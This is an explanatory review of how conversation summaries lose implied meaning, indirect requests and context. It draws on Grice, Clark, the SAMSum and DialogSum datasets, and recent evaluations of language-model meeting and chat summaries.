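# Pragmatic failures in conversation summarisation: how models lose intent, implied meaning and context

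## What a conversation summary has to recover beyond the words

Conversation summarisation turns a transcript, in which each turn is labelled with the speaker's name, into a few third-person sentences for a reader who was not there or no longer remembers. The conversations range from chats between friends to business meetings, customer-service exchanges and medical consultations. Most summarisation systems are now language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text to continue a piece of writing. Their summaries are usually abstractive, which means they are written in new sentences instead of copied from the important turns.

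In *CADS*, a review that started from 1,262 papers, Kirstein, Wahle and colleagues (2024) define the aim of dialogue summarisation as condensing a conversation into its key points, including points that a reader has to infer. They place implied content under "comprehension", one of six groups of difficulties, and find that researchers in the field had done little work on it.

Implied content belongs to pragmatics, the branch of linguistics that studies what people mean and do with words on a particular occasion. A pragmatic failure occurs when a summary reports the words acceptably but gets wrong what a speaker meant or did by saying them. Moving a meeting from Tuesday to Thursday is a factual error, while turning "I suppose I could" into a firm promise is a pragmatic failure. A reader checking the summary against the transcript may well miss the false promise, because the transcript contains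 similar words.

### Saying and meaning

The usual starting point is an article by the philosopher Paul Grice (1975), in *Logic and Conversation*. Grice observes that talk is normally a joint effort with some accepted purpose, and that people expect each other to contribute what the purpose requires at that moment. He calls this the cooperative principle and sorts the more specific expectations under four headings, the maxims:

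- Quantity: give as much information as the exchange needs. (Grice adds "and no more", with some doubt about whether he needs that part.)
- Quality: do not say what you believe to be false, or what you lack adequate evidence for.
- Relation: be relevant.
- Manner: be clear, brief and orderly.

People often break these maxims, and the theory allows for it, since it requires only that listeners assume the speaker is cooperating at some level when they interpret what is said. In one of Grice's examples, a driver beside a stalled car tells a passer-by that he is out of petrol, and the passer-by answers that there is a garage round the corner. The answer would be irrelevant if the garage were shut or had no petrol, so the passer-by conveys that it is, or at least may be, open and selling petrol. This is an implicature, a meaning that a speaker conveys without stating it and that the listener works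 out from the words and the context.

Speakers can also produce an implicature by breaking a maxim so openly that the listener has to look for another reading. Grice explains irony this way. Suppose A says "X is a fine friend" when everyone present knows that X has just betrayed A's secret to a business rival. A cannot sincerely mean this, so the audience looks for a related meaning and settles on the opposite.

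### Ana, Ben and Friday

The following exchange is constructed. Ana asks, "Are you coming on Friday?" Ben answers, "My sister's flight lands at six." Most people who overheard this would conclude that Ben is not coming. Grice's conditions for an implicature give the steps:

1. Ben has stated a fact about a flight. Taken literally it does not answer the question, since it mentions neither Friday nor coming.
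2. Nothing suggests that Ben is refusing to cooperate, so Ana presumes that his reply bears on her question.
3. The obvious way for it to do so is for the flight to get in the way. For that, Ana has to suppose that it lands on Friday, that six is roughly when the event takes place, and that Ben means to meet his sister. None of this is in the words. Some of it comes from general knowledge (people fetch relatives from airports) and some from what Ana knows about the plan.
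4. Ben can expect Ana to work this out, and he does nothing to stop her. So he has conveyed that he is not coming.

A literal summary would read: "Ana asks Ben whether he is coming on Friday. Ben says his sister's flight lands at six." This is accurate, but a reader who wants to know how many chairs to put out has to work out what Ben meant, with less information than Ana had. "Ben probably can't come on Friday because of his sister's flight" is more useful. It includes "probably" because Ben has not given a definite answer.

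Ben could still add, "But she's getting a taxi, so I'll see you at seven." Now he is coming, and he has not contradicted himself, because the flight still lands at six. A speaker can withdraw an implicature with a later remark without contradiction, a property called cancelability. Had Ben begun with "I'm not coming", the same follow-up would have been a contradiction or a change of mind. The right reading of his first reply may therefore depend on something he writes thirty turns later, and a summariser that settles on a reading too early can report the opposite of what the two agreed.

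The *Implicature* entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contains a very similar exchange. Alan asks Barb whether she is going to Paul's party, and Barb says that she has to work. She could cancel the implied "no" by adding that she might be able to leave early. The implication depends on the question as well as the reply. If Alan had asked what she was doing that day, the same words would have conveyed only that she was going to work.

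Background that appears nowhere in the transcript can matter just as much. Suppose Friday's plan is a surprise welcome at the airport for Ben's sister, and Ana, who is organising it, wants to know whether Ben will be there. Then "My sister's flight lands at six" means yes instead of no and also gives the time, even though the two lines of dialogue are the same.

### Common ground and words that point

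Those two versions of Friday differ in their common ground, which is what the speakers each assume the other already knows and therefore leave unsaid. The psychologist Herbert Clark (2025), in *Common Ground*, distinguishes communal common ground, which people share as members of a group (dentists, French Canadians), from personal common ground, which comes from experiences particular people have had together. A language model's training text covers much of what dentists share but not what Ana and Ben arranged last week, so the model can only guess at the arrangement unless it appears in the transcript or somebody supplies it separately.

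Common ground also requires people to know that they share the same information. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Ground in Pragmatics* (2024), Betty emails Fred and Barney that she will be in town tomorrow. If she writes to them separately, each man knows about the visit but neither knows that the other does. If she writes to both in one message, the visit is common ground, and Fred can presumably ask Barney "Shall we take her to lunch?" without further explanation. Someone who later reads only Fred's question can't tell who "her" is or why he is asking.

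Pronouns like Fred's "her" rely on common ground, and so do deictic words. Deixis is the use of words such as "today", "there", "I" and "you", which refer to different things depending on who is speaking, when and where. A summary has a different writer and usually a different time and place, so these words need translating. Ana's "you" has to become "Ben", and "on Friday" may need a date if the reader opens the summary three weeks later. Sometimes a word can't be translated, as when somebody points and says that the museum is "over there", because the transcript doesn't record the gesture.

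People in a conversation can ask each other what they mean. Clark quotes a real exchange in which Roger asks Nina whether she and her husband have a car. Nina is unsure of the phrase and repeats it back, Roger confirms it, and only then does she answer no. Clark calls this process grounding, in which speakers check as they go that they have understood each other well enough for their purposes. A summariser usually cannot do this, because it receives a finished transcript and, like an eavesdropper, cannot question the speakers.

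### Requests in the form of questions

An indirect speech act is an utterance whose form differs from its function, such as a question that serves as a request. A standard example, used in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* entry, is "Could you close the door?" A cooperative hearer closes the door rather than just answering "yes". A summary should therefore record that the speaker asked someone to close the door. "She enquired whether he was able to close the door" keeps the form but, in almost any setting, misreports what happened.

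### How far the theory goes

Grice's account explains an inference quite well once we know what the inference is, but it is much worse at predicting it in advance. People who say "Some athletes smoke" often convey that not all do. The textbook explanation is that a cooperative speaker would have made the stronger claim, that all athletes smoke, if it were true. But "several athletes smoke" is also a stronger claim, and hardly anyone who says "some" means to deny "several". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this as an open problem for the theory.

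Speakers can also imply things without being cooperative. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, a prosecutor asks a defendant whether he was in the bank on the day of the robbery, and he replies that he took his mother to the hospital that day. He implies that he was not at the bank, possibly to mislead the jury. A good summary would record that he suggested he was elsewhere, without stating it as fact.

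Grice accepted that an implicature can be indeterminate. When several explanations would each make sense of a remark, the speaker may convey nothing more definite than "one of these". So in some conversations no single sentence correctly states what somebody meant, and two careful summarisers could reasonably differ.

The main rival account is Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson's relevance theory, which replaces the maxims and the cooperative principle with a single principle of relevance (Allott, 2018, *Conversational implicature*). Roughly, an utterance is relevant to listeners if it makes a worthwhile difference to their picture of the world, and more relevant the less effort it takes to process. Listeners therefore look for a reading that is worth the effort. Seals and Shalin (2023), in *Discourse over Discourse*, apply the idea to conversation summaries, where a misleading line means readers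 must make the extra effort of going back to the transcript. The choice between the two theories probably matters little for describing summary errors, since in both the listener combines the words with context and background knowledge.

### Why news articles pose the problem less sharply

For years, most summarisation research used text by a single author, especially news. Clark notes that reporters have to make themselves understood without feedback, so they must estimate what knowledge they share with their readers and write for that. A journalist does in advance much of the work that Ana did for herself. A politician's evasive reply is as hard to interpret in a newspaper as in a chat, but the article often explains what the reply amounted to.

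Conversations are also laid out differently from news. Gliwa, Mochol and colleagues (2019), in *SAMSum Corpus*, point out that a news article has a clear flow of information and is written in the third person. In a chat, important information is scattered across several people's messages, an answer may come a few messages after its question, and people refer to themselves as "I". The paper's results also show how much the order of a news article helps with summarising it. On a standard news collection, only one of seven trained models beat simply copying the first three sentences on all three word-overlap scores. Chats offered no comparable shortcut, as every trained model beat the best simple method, which was to copy the three longest messages.

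They also had two linguists rate summaries from −1 (poor or irrelevant) to 1 (understandable and a fair overview). News summaries averaged 0.18 and chat summaries −0.50. The models date from 2019, so these ratings don't show how large the gap is in current systems, and they don't separate pragmatic failures from other mistakes.

### SAMSum and DialogSum

Much of the evidence about conversation summaries comes from two English datasets. Of the papers Kirstein and colleagues reviewed, 68 used SAMSum and 26 used DialogSum.

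Gliwa and colleagues built SAMSum, a collection of 16,369 messenger chats, with 14,732 for training, 818 for validation and 819 for testing. About three quarters of the chats have two participants, and each has 3 to 30 messages. The team found no suitable collection of messenger conversations, so they asked linguists to invent chats like the ones they have every day, with slang, emoticons and typos. Language experts then wrote one summary of each chat, which had to be rather short, extract the important information, name the participants and use the third person. Two linguists checked 50 of the chats, and both accepted 94% as plausible and possible to summarise.

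In the chat that Gliwa and colleagues print as their example, Blair reminds Chuck that they are seeing the wedding planner after work at a restaurant called Nonna Rita's. Chuck asks whether he can order the seafood tagliatelle, which he has been dreaming about since last month, and they laugh about the spaghetti that ended up on Diane's white blouse. The human summary records the meeting and then adds, "The tagliatelle served at Nonna Rita's are very good." Nobody says this in the chat. The summariser reasonably inferred it from Chuck's craving, but recorded one man's taste as a fact about the restaurant. Models trained on such summaries have this kind of error in their training data. The chat also doesn't make clear who Diane is, though she may be the wedding planner. One person wrote both sides of the chat, so only that writer could know what Blair and Chuck know about her.

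Another SAMSum chat contains an indirect request. Lilly is running late, and Gabriel offers to order food for her. She says it is a good idea and adds that "pasta with salmon and basil is always very tasty here". This is literally a comment on the menu, but the human summariser took it as an order and wrote that Gabriel would get the dish for her. Gliwa and colleagues print five models' summaries of this chat, and none has Gabriel ordering for Lilly. Two have the pair ordering the pasta together, and another has Lilly ordering when she arrives.

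DialogSum covers everyday spoken conversation on topics such as shopping, work, travel and visits to the doctor. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *DIALOGSUM*, took 13,460 dialogues from three existing collections and a website for practising English, and kept 500 for validation and 500 for testing. The dialogues average 131 tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with 94 in SAMSum. Annotators summarised them from an observer's perspective, in formal language and at no more than a fifth of the original length. To capture pragmatic content, they had to describe important emotions and state the speakers' intents where they could clearly identify them. Each test dialogue has three summaries by different people.

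In one of the dialogues, a guest checking out of a hotel asks for the bill, and the clerk hands it over with the words "Here you are." The guest disputes a 30-dollar laundry charge, the clerk corrects the bill, and the guest replies, "Okay, here you are." The clerk says goodbye. Chen and colleagues explain that a human reader understands the guest's "here you are" as paying and the goodbye as the end of the check-out, although neither speaker mentions payment. The clerk had used the same three words to hand over the bill. Chen and colleagues conclude that a summary has to cover what speakers are doing as well as what they are saying. Of the three summaries their annotators wrote, however, only one records that the guest pays.

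Writers invented most of the conversations in both datasets. Much of DialogSum's material comes from websites and listening exams for learners of English, whose writers have good reason to be clear to an outsider. Old friends or long-standing colleagues probably leave more unsaid than either dataset suggests.

### Kinds of system, and two measures of a summary

Developers use datasets like these to train models as well as test them. A fine-tuned summariser is a smaller model, such as BART, trained on pairs of dialogues and summaries. BART first learned from general text by restoring passages that its developers had deliberately damaged. Larger models can often summarise from a written request, without this fine-tuning, because of instruction tuning, which is further training on examples in which a response carries out an instruction. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write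 out intermediate steps before it answers. Only tests on actual summaries can show whether those steps resemble Ana's.

Chen and colleagues ran an early test of this general kind on UniLMv2, fine-tuned on DialogSum. A judge picked 39 dialogues with an important intent and checked whether each summary identified it. The human summaries did so in 84.6% of cases on average, UniLMv2 in 69.2%, and a model without pretraining in 15.4%. The test relied on one judge, and the gap between the human average and UniLMv2 is only six dialogues. "Intent" here meant only the speaker's reason for starting the conversation, such as wanting an annual physical. People often state that openly, so the result is only a loose measure of how well summaries capture implied meaning.

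Two more general measures recur in work on summaries. Faithfulness is the degree to which the conversation supports what is in the summary. Completeness is the share of the conversation's important content that the summary contains. A summary can do well on one and poorly on the other, as the example of Ana and Ben shows. Suppose the important content is that Ana asked about Friday and that Ben is probably not coming. The literal summary is entirely faithful but only half complete. The summary "Ben can't come because he is collecting his sister from the airport" roughly covers both points, but the trip to the airport is a circumstantial inference, meaning a statement in a summary that the conversation makes plausible but does not directly support. A strict checker would prefer the literal summary, even though it omits that Ben is probably not coming. Scores for implied meaning therefore depend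 a good deal on what counts as support.

### The types of failure

Ana and Ben's exchange, with a few additions, can illustrate each of the main types:

- The summary repeats an indirect answer, request or agreement literally. ("Ben says his sister's flight lands at six.")
- It states a circumstantial inference as fact. ("Ben is driving to the airport on Friday.")
- It takes sarcasm, a joke or a tone of voice at face value. Ben adds "Can't wait to spend another evening in arrivals", and the summary has him looking forward to it.
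- It credits a statement, action or attitude to the wrong speaker, which is misattribution ("Ana's sister lands at six"), or it reports something a speaker said as an established fact, which is viewpoint distortion. Ben grumbles that the airline is always late, and the summary reads "The airline is always late."
- It loses context, either from another turn, such as Ben's remark about the taxi, or from outside the transcript, such as the plan for a surprise welcome.

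## Indirect answers, requests and agreements

In the exchange about Friday, the meaning came from one question and one reply, but it often takes more turns. In another constructed example, Ana asks whether Ben could lend her some folding chairs. Ben asks how many she needs, Ana says eight if he has them, and Ben says he'll look in the garage tonight. A fair summary would be "Ana asked to borrow eight folding chairs, and Ben will check whether he has them", but no single message contains all of this.

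To write this, a summariser first has to pair Ana's request with Ben's second message, since his first was a question. Then it has to work out what the reply does. Ben has promised to look for the chairs and implied that Ana can borrow them if he finds them, but he hasn't promised her eight chairs. Finally, it has to choose a verb that commits Ben to only that much. "Ben agreed to lend Ana eight chairs" is too strong, and "Ben said he would look in his garage" doesn't explain why. To help with the second step, researchers have trained summarisers on turns labelled by function. They have also tested that step separately with multiple-choice questions about indirect replies.

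### Pairing a question with its answer

Many turns come in adjacency pairs, in which the first turn sets up the second. *Responding to Indirect Speech Acts* (Clark, 1979) lists questions and answers, requests and promises to comply, and offers and their acceptance or refusal. Despite the name, the two turns can be some distance apart.

In one SAMSum chat, Paul asks Cindy what colour flowers he should get. She rules out yellow, turns down pink and suggests "maybe red". When he presses her for a colour and a type, she writes "ugh, red roses!" The human summary has Paul buying red roses on Cindy's advice, although he never says that he will. Gliwa and colleagues print summaries of this chat by five models from 2019, and none of them has Paul buying red roses. One reads "paul and cindy don't like red roses", presumably because of the "ugh". In two others Cindy buys the roses, and in another she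 doesn't know what colour to get. The fifth correctly reports Paul's question but leaves out the answer.

The two summaries with Cindy as the buyer came from versions of Fast Abs RL, a system that picks out important messages and rewrites each one separately. Cindy's last message, read alone, gives no sign that someone else is doing the shopping. Gliwa and colleagues report that this system quite often got the outcome of a discussion wrong, though they give no count. Current language models can usually read the whole chat at once, so this cause matters less now. It could return if a developer splits a long transcript and summarises each piece separately.

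In another chat, Ashleigh opens with "looks like we're going to the cinema!!" and Peter replies, "you got the job??" She had got the job, and the two had probably agreed to celebrate at the cinema, so her message was an indirect announcement, which Peter understood. One model's summary was "ashleigh got the job at the cinema", which wrongly makes the cinema her workplace.

### Seals and Shalin on requests and relevance

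Seals and Shalin argue that mistakes like these reflect a pragmatic weakness throughout conversational AI, including voice assistants and chatbots. In their view, summarising a conversation, or "discourse over discourse", exposes this weakness. They say developers have made impressive progress with grammar and literal meaning but have paid much less attention to what people use language to do.

Seals and Shalin make the case with constructed examples. Linguists traditionally put a star in front of a sentence that no competent speaker would accept, and Seals and Shalin extend this to replies and summaries that are grammatical but pragmatically wrong. They call these "Turing Test Triggers", because such a line would reveal the machine to someone trying to tell it from a person. Existing systems and their own experience with chatbots and voice assistants inspired the examples. Constructed examples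 can show clearly what a failure looks like and why it matters to a reader, but not how often any system fails, which Seals and Shalin don't measure. Only two of their starred examples are summaries, and the others are poor replies or questions from an automated system.

In the example that bears most directly on requests, an interviewer asks a patient, "Can you give me an example of that?" The patient answers that if somebody is annoying, they will probably let that person know until it stops. The starred summary of this answer is "Yeah". Seals and Shalin would accept "I would let them know they're annoying me." (Even this version drops the patient's "probably".)

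The interviewer's question is an indirect speech act. It literally asks whether the patient can give an example, but its purpose is to get one. "Yeah" answers only the literal question. Seals and Shalin use relevance theory to explain how this harms the summary. A reader who takes "Yeah" at face value learns nothing about how the patient handles annoyance and may conclude that the patient was flippant. A reader who suspects a mistake has to go back to the interview. This explains well why the summary is useless, but it doesn't predict which systems will produce such summaries, or when.

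Seals and Shalin divide failures of relevance into those that lose meaning and those that ignore context. In another example of lost meaning, a driver tells a voice assistant that they want to go to Cleveland and asks whether any construction would slow the trip. The assistant fetches directions and ignores the question. A summary that said "The user wanted directions to Cleveland" would repeat the assistant's mistake, because it leaves out the driver's worry about delays.

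A reply can also answer a question while rejecting an assumption behind it. In another example, an automated interviewer asks whether a patient still goes to therapy, which assumes that the patient once did. The patient replies, "I don't, I never went to therapy." Seals and Shalin's suggested summary, in the style of clinical notes, is that the patient is not currently in therapy and denies having been in the past. "The patient no longer goes to therapy" would be consistent with "I don't" but would wrongly imply that the patient used to go.

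### What people answer when someone asks "Can you...?"

Seals and Shalin rely on Clark's experiments for their claim that people respond to the indirect meaning of a request. In five experiments, a caller phoned 950 businesses in the San Francisco area, made one ordinary request of each, and wrote down the reply. The table gives results for six of the requests. Some rows do not add up to 100% because Clark counted misunderstandings and other unusable replies separately.

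| Request | Number asked | Yes or no only | Yes or no, plus the information | Information only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could you tell me what time you close tonight? | 30 | 0% | 0% | 97% |
| Would you mind telling me what time you close tonight? | 30 | 0% | 23% | 70% |
| Can you tell me what the interest is on your regular savings account? | 50 | 0% | 16% | 84% |
| The same savings question, but beginning "Are you able to tell me" | 50 | 4% | 30% | 64% |
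| Do you close before seven tonight? | 30 | 13% | 57% | 27% |
| Does a fifth of Jim Beam cost more than $5 (or $6)? | 100 | 22% | 31% | 46% |

The savings-account question beginning "Can you" is the closest to the interviewer's, and none of the 50 bank clerks answered it with a bare yes. Clark explains this with what he calls the minimum move rule, under which an expected reply must at least deal with the last meaning in the chain, here the request for the interest rate. Giving the rate also shows that the clerk can give it. "Yes, I can" doesn't supply the rate, so it suggests that the clerk has misunderstood or is being deliberately unhelpful.

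Clark also offers a simple model of how the listener decides what to answer. Let *q* be the listener's estimate of the probability that the caller seriously wants an answer to the literal question, and *r* the estimated probability that she means the indirect request. In the version Clark prefers, the listener answers the literal question with probability *q* and then gives the requested information with probability *r*. A listener who skips the literal question always gives the information. The chance of a bare yes or no is therefore *q*(1 − *r*). For "Can you tell me what the interest is", the values estimated from the replies are 0.16 for *q* and 1 for *r*, so a bare yes should never occur. For "Do you close before seven tonight?", *q* is 0.72 and *r* is 0.81, so the chance of a bare yes or no is about 14%.

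The wording of a request matters a good deal. "Can you tell me" is a conventional way of asking for information, and hardly anyone takes it as a question about ability. "Do you close before seven?" might be a request for the closing time, or the caller might only want to know about seven, so a summariser that treated every yes as an incomplete answer would also make mistakes. The situation matters too. Clark compares asking two people for the square root of ten, one who is already reading out square roots from a table and one who is reading the newspaper. The speaker may really want to know whether the person with the newspaper can help.

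Of the 30 merchants who were asked "Would you mind telling me" when they closed, seven answered the literal question. Six of those seven said "yes", "yeah" or "uh huh", which literally means that they did mind, and then told the caller their closing time. A literal summary would record six refusals, even though all six merchants did what the caller asked.

These results come from strangers asking shops and banks for routine facts, and the staff had little reason to be evasive. A patient or a colleague may have several reasons to avoid a question, so the summariser can't assume that their answer contains a helpful reply, and the evasion itself might be the most important thing to record.

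### Reporting what speakers do

Chen and colleagues want summaries to cover what speakers do as well as what they say, and point to the verbs in DialogSum's human summaries. One summary uses "explains" for a doctor's several answers about what an examination covers. In another dialogue, about a shipment of wool, the buyer accepts the price but worries about slow delivery, and the seller arranges an earlier ship. The buyer then offers to draft the agreement and sign it straight away, and the seller replies, "By all means." According to the human summary, the two agree to sign because the seller could speed up the delivery. "Agree" covers what both of them did over several turns, and nobody in the dialogue gives the faster delivery as the reason for signing.

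Models of the time often missed such connections. Chen and colleagues chose 70 test dialogues in which all three human summaries used a linking word such as "since", and asked linguists to rate summaries from two models. Only 20% of those from UniLMv2, the stronger model, described the main events reasonably and linked them correctly. Another 37% described the events well but had no linking word, and 43% had the events or the link wrong. This matters for agreements because people often attach conditions to what they agree to. Without the delivery date, the wool summary would read as if the buyer had simply accepted the seller's terms.

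In the first human ratings of intent in DialogSum, UniLMv2 scored below the human summarisers. *DialogSum Challenge* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2022) reports a second set of ratings, from a competition in which four teams built systems for the dataset. One annotator scored the systems' summaries from −1 (intent all wrong) to 1 (all correct). The averages ranged from 0.72 to 0.82 on 50 dialogues from the public test set, and from 0.70 to 0.80 on 20 new dialogues.

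Converted to the same scale, the earlier results are about 0.69 for people and 0.38 for UniLMv2. They can't really be compared with the competition systems' 0.82, so they don't show that models caught up with people within a year. The earlier judge had to call each summary right or wrong and considered only dialogues with an important intent, while the later annotator could give 0 for a partly correct summary. The competition also has no intent scores for human summaries, so its systems can't be compared with people on the same test.

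The organisers' published examples of errors are more informative than the averages. In one dialogue, a speaker has to catch the nine-thirty train, and Tom replies, "What's the hurry?" and "You've plenty of time yet." Tom is telling the other person to relax, but a system from universities in Patna and Prague summarised the exchange as both of them being in a hurry to catch the train.

In another dialogue, between two unemployed people, one brings up a training programme for electricians, the other says the position "sounded great", and the first proposes that they find out how to apply. In the human summary, one suggests the programme and the other agrees. The same system's summary included the suggestion but left out the agreement. This is a milder error, and arguably a cautious one, because the dialogue ends with the proposal unanswered. The human summariser took the earlier enthusiasm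 as agreement.

The organisers' example of a wrong intent is more debatable. A customer asks for stamps and has a letter registered. In the human summary, the customer wants to send a letter. A system wrote that the clerk helps the customer buy stamps for a registered letter, and the organisers count this as a mistake. It seems a reasonable description of what the customer asked for, though it leaves out why. Ratings of intent depend on how much of a speaker's unstated purpose the annotator expects a summary to include.

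### Tentative plans reported as decisions

The choice of verb in a business meeting summary matters because people who missed the meeting may act on the summary. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) contains a checklist of possible errors for LLM judges. One error is presenting suggestions, tentative plans or open issues as firm decisions, or the reverse. Another is claiming that participants jointly agreed to something that only one of them expressed. A later revision added the error of reporting superseded versions as final. The checklist lists errors to look for but doesn't measure how often they happen.

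*GADR* (Da Silva and Gama, 2026) provides some evidence from real meetings. Its workflow uses Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to turn a transcript into architecture decision records, short documents that state a software design decision, its context, the alternatives and the consequences. These records are more specialised than ordinary summaries, but both require recovering what a group decided. The meetings came from four student teams and one group of senior researchers. Expert architects listed 23 decisions in the transcripts, and the workflow's 17 records covered about 18 of them.

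Some of the records, however, presented options as adopted or rejected when the teams had only discussed them. A team designing an online game had discussed a way of organising its code, and the workflow recorded it as adopted. Another team's record listed Amazon's Lambda service as a rejected alternative, which the experts also judged too definite. A member of a third team pointed out that a script listed among the decisions had only been a possibility. Da Silva and Gama don't count these cases. Students rating the records of their own meetings agreed with the extracted decision in 52 of 55 ratings, though they may have filled in from memory what the transcript left open.

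The design of the workflow may have contributed. One step checks the draft decisions for overlaps, fragments, omissions, procedural matters and duplicates, but these checks don't cover whether the team had settled the question. The template also has a "Decision" section but no obvious place to record that the team didn't reach one. Da Silva and Gama recommend that future versions show the status of each decision.

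Style instructions can add to this problem. *You need to MIMIC to get FAME* (2025), on generating artificial meetings, includes a prompt for rewriting Wikipedia articles as meeting summaries, with instructions to avoid phrases such as "participants mentioned" and to "Frame points as decisions or facts". Its recommended phrases include the suitably careful "The team proposed...", but also "It was agreed...", which does not identify who agreed. The prompt is meant to imitate a style, and nobody has shown that it causes errors in real summaries. But a model that follows such instructions has little room to report that people discussed something without reaching a decision.

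The most detailed recent figures come from question answering rather than summarisation. In *Evaluation-as-Search*, Khairy, Hosseinkashi and colleagues (2026) tested three OpenAI models as meeting assistants on 20 transcripts of design meetings, research meetings and parliamentary sessions. Of the 1,049 unsatisfactory answers they found, 13.4% overstated how final a decision was, and 10.4% invented an action item or made one more specific than the discussion allowed, for instance by adding an owner or due date. Another 4.0% misreported someone's reasons, for example by attributing an objection to cost when the speaker had talked about appearance.

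These percentages show how the failures divide among categories, not how often they occur in ordinary use. The test program learned which kinds of question produced bad answers and then used more of them. Language models also judged the answers and sorted the failures into categories.

Khairy and colleagues single out invented action items as the distinctive failure of GPT-5.2-chat, the strongest of the three models, because they made up 15.8% of its failures and a smaller share of the others'. But GPT-5.2-chat failed less often overall. Converting the percentages to counts gives about 28 invented action items for GPT-5.2-chat, 29 for the older GPT-4.1 and 52 for the smaller GPT-4.1-mini, on similar numbers of questions. The gap in overstated decisions was much larger, with about 15 for GPT-5.2-chat and 61 for GPT-4.1. This evidence suggests that GPT-5.2-chat was much better than GPT-4.1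 at not presenting undecided matters as decided, but no better at avoiding invented action items. The search adapted to each model separately, so the comparison is rough.

All three models did worse on the design meetings than on the parliamentary sessions. For GPT-5.2-chat, 7.0% of answers about design meetings were unsatisfactory, compared with 3.4% for parliamentary sessions. One likely reason is that a parliament has formal procedures for reaching a decision, while four people designing a remote control may settle a point with "yeah, okay" and reopen it later.

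Evidence from actual meeting summaries is broader but harder to interpret. *Evaluating AI Meeting Summaries with a Reusable Cross-Domain Pipeline* (Zhong, Wang and Zhang, 2026) compared 340 summaries by three OpenAI models with structured references for 114 meetings. GPT-5.1 had the highest completeness score, 0.886, while GPT-4.1-mini had the highest average accuracy, at only 0.583. These scores cover every kind of claim, so they don't show how much of the inaccuracy involved decisions. The references list decisions separately, but language models wrote their first drafts. If a draft recorded a tentative plan as a decision and no reviewer caught it, a summary with the same mistake would score well.

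In customer support, the most important commitment is usually the agent's promise to do something after the call. *Incremental Summarization for Customer Support via Progressive Note-Taking and Agent Feedback* (2025) includes a check for "fake commitment", which tests whether the summary correctly interprets the follow-up action the agent promised. The check covers only promises that appear in the summary. If the agent promised a refund by Friday and the summary omits that promise, the summary still passes, and the next agent to open the file won't know that the customer is expecting a refund.

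## Inferences that the summary states as fact

A summary that only repeats Ben's remark about the flight leaves the reader to work out that he isn't coming. Summarisers also make the opposite mistake of guessing what the speakers left unsaid and reporting the guess as if someone had said it.

*Analyzing LLM Behavior in Dialogue Summarization* (Ferracane, Lipton and Ramprasad, 2024) includes a chat between Greg and Betsy. Greg opens with "Hi, honey" and says he has to stay late at work. When Betsy asks about Johnny, Greg asks her to pick him up. She can't, because she is working late too, and she reminds Greg that Tuesdays are his days "in the kindergarten". GPT-4 (OpenAI, 2023) wrote that this leads to a conflict because somebody has to collect "their son Johnny". Neither Greg nor Betsy says Johnny is their son. He probably is, but he could be Betsy's son from an earlier relationship, or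 a grandson who lives with them.

Ferracane and colleagues trace such gaps to Grice's maxim of quantity. Greg and Betsy both know who Johnny is, so saying so would give more information than they need. The reader of the summary doesn't know, and the model supplies the missing fact by circumstantial inference from the word "honey", the shared pick-up duties and the kindergarten, as in the example of Ben's trip to the airport.

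The maxim explains why the transcript has a gap, but not what is missing. In another of their examples, Peyton complains that Cameron still hasn't brought a video game, and Cameron replies, "Honey, I am not having enough time to come home." The summary states that Peyton is Cameron's daughter. The researchers find this plausible, but the evidence is weaker than in Johnny's case. Greg also calls Betsy "honey", and Peyton could be a son or a partner.

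### The annotation study

Both examples come from a study in which Ferracane and colleagues had GPT-4 and Alpaca-13B, a much smaller instruction-tuned model, summarise dialogues from SAMSum and DialogSum. They used a zero-shot prompt, which asks for a summary without showing the model any examples. Earlier researchers had used the same dialogues to check BART and similar fine-tuned summarisers, so Ferracane and colleagues could compare all the models on the same material.

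Two linguists with fact-checking experience marked the shortest passages in each summary that misrepresented the dialogue or added something it didn't support. Their pairwise F1, which scores one annotator's markings against the other's as the correct answer, was 66.94%, so they agreed on roughly two thirds of what they marked. Their instructions help to explain the disagreement. New information counted as an error only if it was "neither common knowledge nor a logical inference", and people disagree about whether "their son" is a logical inference.

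One of the paper's authors, also a linguist, then sorted the errors into six categories:

- Logical errors put events in the wrong order, defy common sense or omit a detail that changes the sense. Jane proposes meeting at 4:30 instead of 5, and the summary has her suggesting a later time.
- Circumstantial inferences include "their son" and "their daughter".
- World knowledge errors add outside facts. A speaker plans to vote for "Biden", and the summary supplies "Joe".
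- Referential errors confuse who or what is meant. One speaker asks the other to call or email, and the summary swaps them round.
- Figurative errors take jokes, metaphors or sarcasm literally.
- Nonsensical errors are ungrammatical passages or repetitions of the prompt.

About 23% of GPT-4's summaries contained at least one inconsistency, a lower rate than for any of the fine-tuned models. The combined rate for GPT-4 and Alpaca was over 30%, because Alpaca did worse than BART overall, although it did at least as well on DialogSum. The researchers compare this with an earlier result for news, where fewer than 5% of GPT-3's summaries had errors. The difference fits the common-ground explanation, since journalists leave less unsaid, although different people judged the news summaries.

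The kinds of error had changed as well:

| | GPT-4 and Alpaca-13B | BART |
|---|---|---|
| Circumstantial inferences, as a share of all errors | about 38% | 1% |
| Logical errors, as a share of all errors | 17% | over 50% |
| Misattributions, as a share of referential errors | 58% | 5% |
| Pronouns or nouns linked to the wrong person or thing, as a share of referential errors | 42% | 95% |

The rise from 1% to 38% is in the share of errors, and a drop in other kinds of error can't explain it. If the number of circumstantial inferences had stayed the same, GPT-4 and Alpaca would have made only about one thirty-eighth as many errors as BART, and they made far more than that.

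The gap could also have widened because the larger models often write longer and more abstract summaries, which leave more room for inference. In addition, earlier teams had marked BART's errors under their own instructions and may not have counted reasonable guesses as errors. BART's 1% is still surprisingly low, given that the human summaries it learned from contain such inferences, like the one about the excellent tagliatelle. Perhaps BART stayed closer to the wording of the dialogue.

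### Newer models

GPT-4 and Alpaca are now several generations old, and no newer study seems to have repeated this annotation with the same categories. The failure still occurs, though. *SAUCE* (2026), which covers summaries of translated conversations, mentions a summary by a DeepSeek model that gives a reason for an approval when the conversation gives none.

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the closest recent check on the same two datasets in *A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization*. They split summaries by 28 models into single facts and had an LLM judge whether the conversation supported each one. On 300 everyday conversations, half from SAMSum and half from DialogSum, the LLM found support for 93.1% of the facts in GPT-5's summaries and 93.9% of those in GPT-4o's. Nearly every model did worse on these everyday conversations than on any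 other kind. GPT-5 reached 98.2% on meetings, which are far longer.

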